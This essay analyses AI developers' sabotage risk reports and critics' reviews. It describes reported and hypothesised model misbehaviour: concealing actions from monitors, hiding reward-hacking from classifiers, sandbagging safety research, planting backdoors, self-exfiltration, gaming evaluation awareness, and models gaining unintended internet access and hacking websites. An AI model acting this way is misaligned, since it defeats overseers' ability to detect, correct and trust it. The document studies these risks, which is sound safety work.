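The claim about hiding plans depends partly on the claim about reliability. Anthropic thought an unreliable model was unlikely to conceal its motives everywhere, especially without reasoning in writing about how to do it. METR mainly disagreed with this step, because a model might avoid mentioning its goals by something like instinct, or learn to in training, without complex reasoning. In that case, evidence that Opus 4 is bad at hiding complex plans does little to show whether it can hide a simple motive.

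The claim about goals depends in turn on the claim about hiding plans, because Anthropic argued that a model this bad at concealment couldn't have fooled the whole audit. Anthropic also had some separate evidence, since its methods had caught the hidden misbehavior in both exercises where researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model. METR found this unsurprising because the behaviors were broad, common and easy to trigger, and it wanted to know whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated ones.

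An error in the first claim would therefore make errors in the other two more likely, so the three together give less protection than independent arguments would.

### Removing the claims from each pathway

Anthropic described nine pathways from sabotage to a possible catastrophe. For each, it listed factors that lowered the risk and rated them weak, moderate or strong. These ratings let us apply the deletion procedure from the previous section. The middle column of the table shows which factors remain for five of the pathways if we grant the critic that Opus 4 has dangerous goals. The last column shows which remain if we also grant that it is much more capable and better at hiding than it appears.

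| Pathway | If it has dangerous goals | If it also has hidden abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work on safety research | People's involvement (moderate), monitoring (weak) | People's involvement |
| Planting backdoors in code | Monitoring and standard security (both moderate) | Standard security, perhaps weakened |
| Leaking company secrets | Only weak factors, such as access limits | Access limits and leak investigations |
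| Copying itself to an outside server | Likely detection (strong), security of the weights (moderate) | Security of the weights, perhaps weakened |
| Misleading a government's decision-makers | Governments' limited use of the model (strong), monitoring (moderate) | Governments' limited use of the model |

The last column omits likely detection because Anthropic expected a model copying itself to reveal its plans in writing and to fail visibly more often than it succeeded. Those expectations come from the claims we have just given up. Anthropic also assessed how secure the weights were against agents less capable than human experts.

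The protections that hold up best are limits on what people let the model do. In 2025, people still took part in all of Anthropic's critical research, so Anthropic thought a model that selectively underperformed was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. A critic can accept most of that reasoning without trusting the model at all. But Anthropic expected this protection to weaken as it automated more of its research.

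Anthropic described its capability findings, alignment findings and safeguards as all "load-bearing" to its argument, and listed changes that would call the report into question. These work like the signposts in Assumption-Based Planning. They include a new model halving Opus 4's failure rate on any of the sabotage tests, and the model carrying out a critical safety function with almost no expert review. Anthropic concluded that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. It regarded those two models' evaluation awareness as a warning sign that models might soon be able to undermine its assessments.

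### What METR's questions uncovered

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, and mostly agreed with the claims about hiding plans and about goals. Its review led Anthropic to correct some of the evidence. METR had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalized the model for revealing misaligned thoughts in its written reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic initially described any such training pressure as negligible, but after looking further found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

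This mattered because Anthropic relied on the model's written reasoning to support two of its three claims. Anthropic attributed the mistake to internal miscommunication, revised the report, and said it had moved away from such training for newer models. But the technical error it disclosed in 2026 still exposed later models' reasoning to reward code.

Another dispute was about cheating on programming tasks. Training against cheating might teach a model to cheat secretly. Anthropic therefore compared how often a classifier flagged cheating when given only the model's reasoning and comments with how often it did so when given everything. Anthropic expected a model that was learning to hide its cheating to keep cheating in its code but show no sign of it in its reasoning. Instead, the two rates moved together. METR replied that it wasn't obvious how the rates should change in such a model,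 so the result was weaker evidence than Anthropic suggested.

An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. The remaining significant issues were that the model might not put misaligned reasoning into writing, that evaluation awareness might have affected the audit more than Anthropic claimed, and that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. METR didn't think any of them changed the conclusion.

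### A new argument for Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic had committed to writing a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its policy would no longer depend on a difficult judgment about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 focuses on coherent misaligned goals, which a model pursues consistently across many kinds of use. Anthropic separately considered context-dependent misalignment, in which a model takes on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations, and admitted that its case against this was weaker.

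Anthropic made four claims:

1. Its standard training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals.
2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without showing it and to carry out long plans, so it would find ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards.

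Anthropic said that none of the first three claims was enough by itself to rule out coherent misaligned goals. It used the same structure in the sabotage section of its broader February risk report, but listed eight pathways instead of nine. The new list no longer included leaks, which Anthropic had found in the pilot to be the hardest pathway to rule out but also the furthest from direct catastrophe.

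The claim about training makes this argument depend less on how the model behaves in tests. Anthropic's researchers had tried to create misaligned models and found that small changes to normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. In one case, they needed intensive extra training to stop a model from readily confessing its hidden objective. A critic can grant that Opus 4.6 recognizes tests and still accept these results as some evidence that this kind of misalignment doesn't arise easily.

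Other support for the claim is less independent. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 score each of its reinforcement learning environments from 0 to 100 on how much it might encourage power-seeking, and no environment scored above 18. A critic who suspects Opus 4.5 of deception as well would discount those scores. Anthropic also relied on the lack of any signs of coherent misaligned goals in widespread use of earlier models. It acknowledged that a model might hold off acting on such goals for many months to avoid getting caught, but thought this very unlikely to happen without earlier failures that gave warning.

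### METR's review and the weeks of public use

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, METR was "uncertain" whether the model was unable to hide misaligned goals. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, and noted that the assessment had missed some minor misbehavior found elsewhere. METR also objected that ruling out bad incentives in reinforcement learning wasn't enough, because misalignment could come from other stages of training.

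METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees, which METR criticized in more detail in its May review of the automated research claim. Anthropic also didn't use strong elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning, when it tested how well the model could hide its reasoning. If we assume the model has hidden capabilities, the February report gives little evidence of how far its actual abilities might exceed the measured ones.

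After Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, METR withdrew or downgraded some objections. For example, METR had been worried because the automated scan of training environments failed to run on 4% of them, but Anthropic explained that people had done a basic check of those environments. Anthropic also said that the sabotage test with the harmful side task had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at it than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that score but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in other experiments. METR (2026) also reviewed a revised report it received in March.

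METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. How much this record should count depends on how likely a dangerous model is to reveal itself so soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and that a safe model never causes a major incident. If a dangerous model would be reckless enough to cause one within weeks 80% of the time, weeks without one lower the reviewer's estimate to about 2%. If it would be patient and cause one that soon only 20% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 8%.

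### Mythos Preview and the first signs of concealment

In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked more closely at the abilities a deceptive model would need, separately assessing opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action. This makes it easier for a critic to say which ability the tests may have underestimated.

The evidence was also more worrying than in February, when Anthropic had said it knew of no case in which Opus 4.6 misbehaved and apparently tried actively to hide it from a monitor that could read its reasoning. In April, Anthropic reported that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, actively concealed what they were doing. It also reported errors in its own training, monitoring and evaluation. Anthropic still judged that the model's ability to deceive was too limited to invalidate the evidence, and it rated the risk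 as very low, but higher than for previous models.

In its original report, Anthropic said there was an achievable path to keeping risks low. In a corrected version, it claimed only "an achievable path to significant improvement" on the alignment failures it had already identified. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't cover failures Anthropic hasn't found, which are the ones a critic of its tests worries about most. For Mythos 5, Anthropic kept its risk rating at very low, though it acknowledged that making Fable 5 generally available had created new ways for harm to arise.

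### How the August report divides up harm

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. It divides misalignment into kinds that Anthropic has reason to think exist, which it calls known, and kinds that it doesn't. It then divides severe unknown misalignment into pervasive, which occurs across a broad range of inputs and should show up in training or testing, and context-dependent, which occurs too narrowly to be sure of showing up. For each of the three resulting kinds,

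expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm not mitigated.

The expected harm from naturally arising misalignment is the sum of these three products. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's conclusions were as follows:

| Kind of misalignment | Before mitigation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to work |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | "Somewhat likely" to work |
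| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely to work |

Most of these conclusions depend on an earlier claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, by which Anthropic means the ability to reason, plan or act in misaligned ways without its oversight detecting it. Anthropic repeatedly treats a lack of evidence for some kind of misalignment as a sign that it is rare or harmless, which makes sense only if the evidence would be visible. It concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

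Some invented numbers show how much can depend on it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it does, it has a 5% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment, and 90% of the resulting harm gets past the mitigations. If it doesn't, those figures are 0.1% and 20%. Taking the harm that the misalignment would do if nobody mitigated it as 1 unit, the expected harm is

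0.05 × 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.001 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0024.

About 92% of this total comes from the 5% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities. An analyst who averaged each factor separately and then multiplied the averages would get only 0.0008, which is too low because misalignment goes unnoticed largely in the same cases where mitigation fails. Anthropic's formula is correct if the share not mitigated refers to cases where misalignment goes unnoticed, but an analyst could easily use a figure for how well the safeguards work in general.

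### Granting the August premises one at a time

If the developer concedes strong covert capabilities, the expected harm in the example rises almost nineteenfold, from 0.0024 to 0.045. Little in the August report would then reassure the critic. The experiments in which researchers struggled to create subtle misalignment would still provide some evidence, but Anthropic had become less confident in them after failures at OpenAI led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

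A critic might assume only that the model can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic argued that this awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a lot, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. He also points out that a model's misalignment could be "context-dependent" in the sense that it depends on the model being confident that nobody is testing it. Such a model might misbehave throughout its real use, yet its misalignment would count as context-dependent because testing doesn't reveal it. If the model can recognize tests, some of the risk therefore moves from the category Anthropic considers very unlikely to the context-dependent category, where Anthropic is less confident. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's arguments about that category weak because they rely mostly on past experience.

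In the critic's worst case, severe and pervasive misalignment already exists and nobody has found it. Anthropic says only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in this case. Mowshowitz rejects even this, because misalignment that has escaped detection has probably escaped mitigation too. That may go slightly too far, since some protections, such as requiring a person to approve important changes, can work even if nobody suspects the model. But Anthropic's argument here relies mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely, so it loses its main support once the misalignment is assumed to exist.

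Granting that the model memorized its alignment tests hurts the risk reports less. It weakens the assessment of the model, but not the evidence from training experiments or real use, unless the model is also hiding its behavior there.

Even a critic who accepts everything about covert capabilities can dispute Anthropic's assumption that its eight pathways represent the main risks well enough. Mowshowitz argues that showing each listed pathway to be unlikely is weak evidence about unlisted ones, because Anthropic designed its defenses with the list in mind. He compares this to judging a model on questions it has already practiced.

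### From "very low" to "low"

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK AISI incident involving Mythos 5 when it published the August report.

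Anthropic thought its specific claims probably still supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" as a precaution. This is a reasonable way to allow for errors in the argument itself, which none of the individual ratings account for.

Mowshowitz agrees with raising the rating but disagrees with Anthropic's view of its claims. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low", so the total couldn't have been "very low". He also questions whether Anthropic would notice misalignment as reliably as it assumes. Models had gained unintended internet access in some of Anthropic's evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review prompted by the events at OpenAI. He is inclined to call the risk "medium".

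This disagreement is hard to settle because Anthropic gives no numerical boundaries for these ratings. In the pilot, Anthropic said it didn't understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. That is honest, but without a numerical limit the developer can't calculate a break-even value, and a critic can't tell how much must be conceded before the risk becomes unacceptable. The August report also reclassified the February risk as "low", so the earlier rating was too optimistic by Anthropic's later standard, although METR had agreed with that rating for Opus 4.6 at the time.

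### Other developers' arguments

Comparable public arguments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder to find. METR used a similar list of assumptions when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. This helps to check a developer's evidence, but it isn't a safety case. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines, which require written dissent, could lead to arguments that address a critic's assumptions directly, but they only set rules for writing a safety case.

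Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found that no company's risk report except Anthropic's on Claude Mythos had explicitly discussed how misalignment might spread between copies of a model while people are using it. If misalignment can spread this way, a problem that begins in a few unusual conversations could become pervasive after testing ends. A developer that rates context-dependent and pervasive misalignment separately would then also have to estimate how often the first turns into the second.
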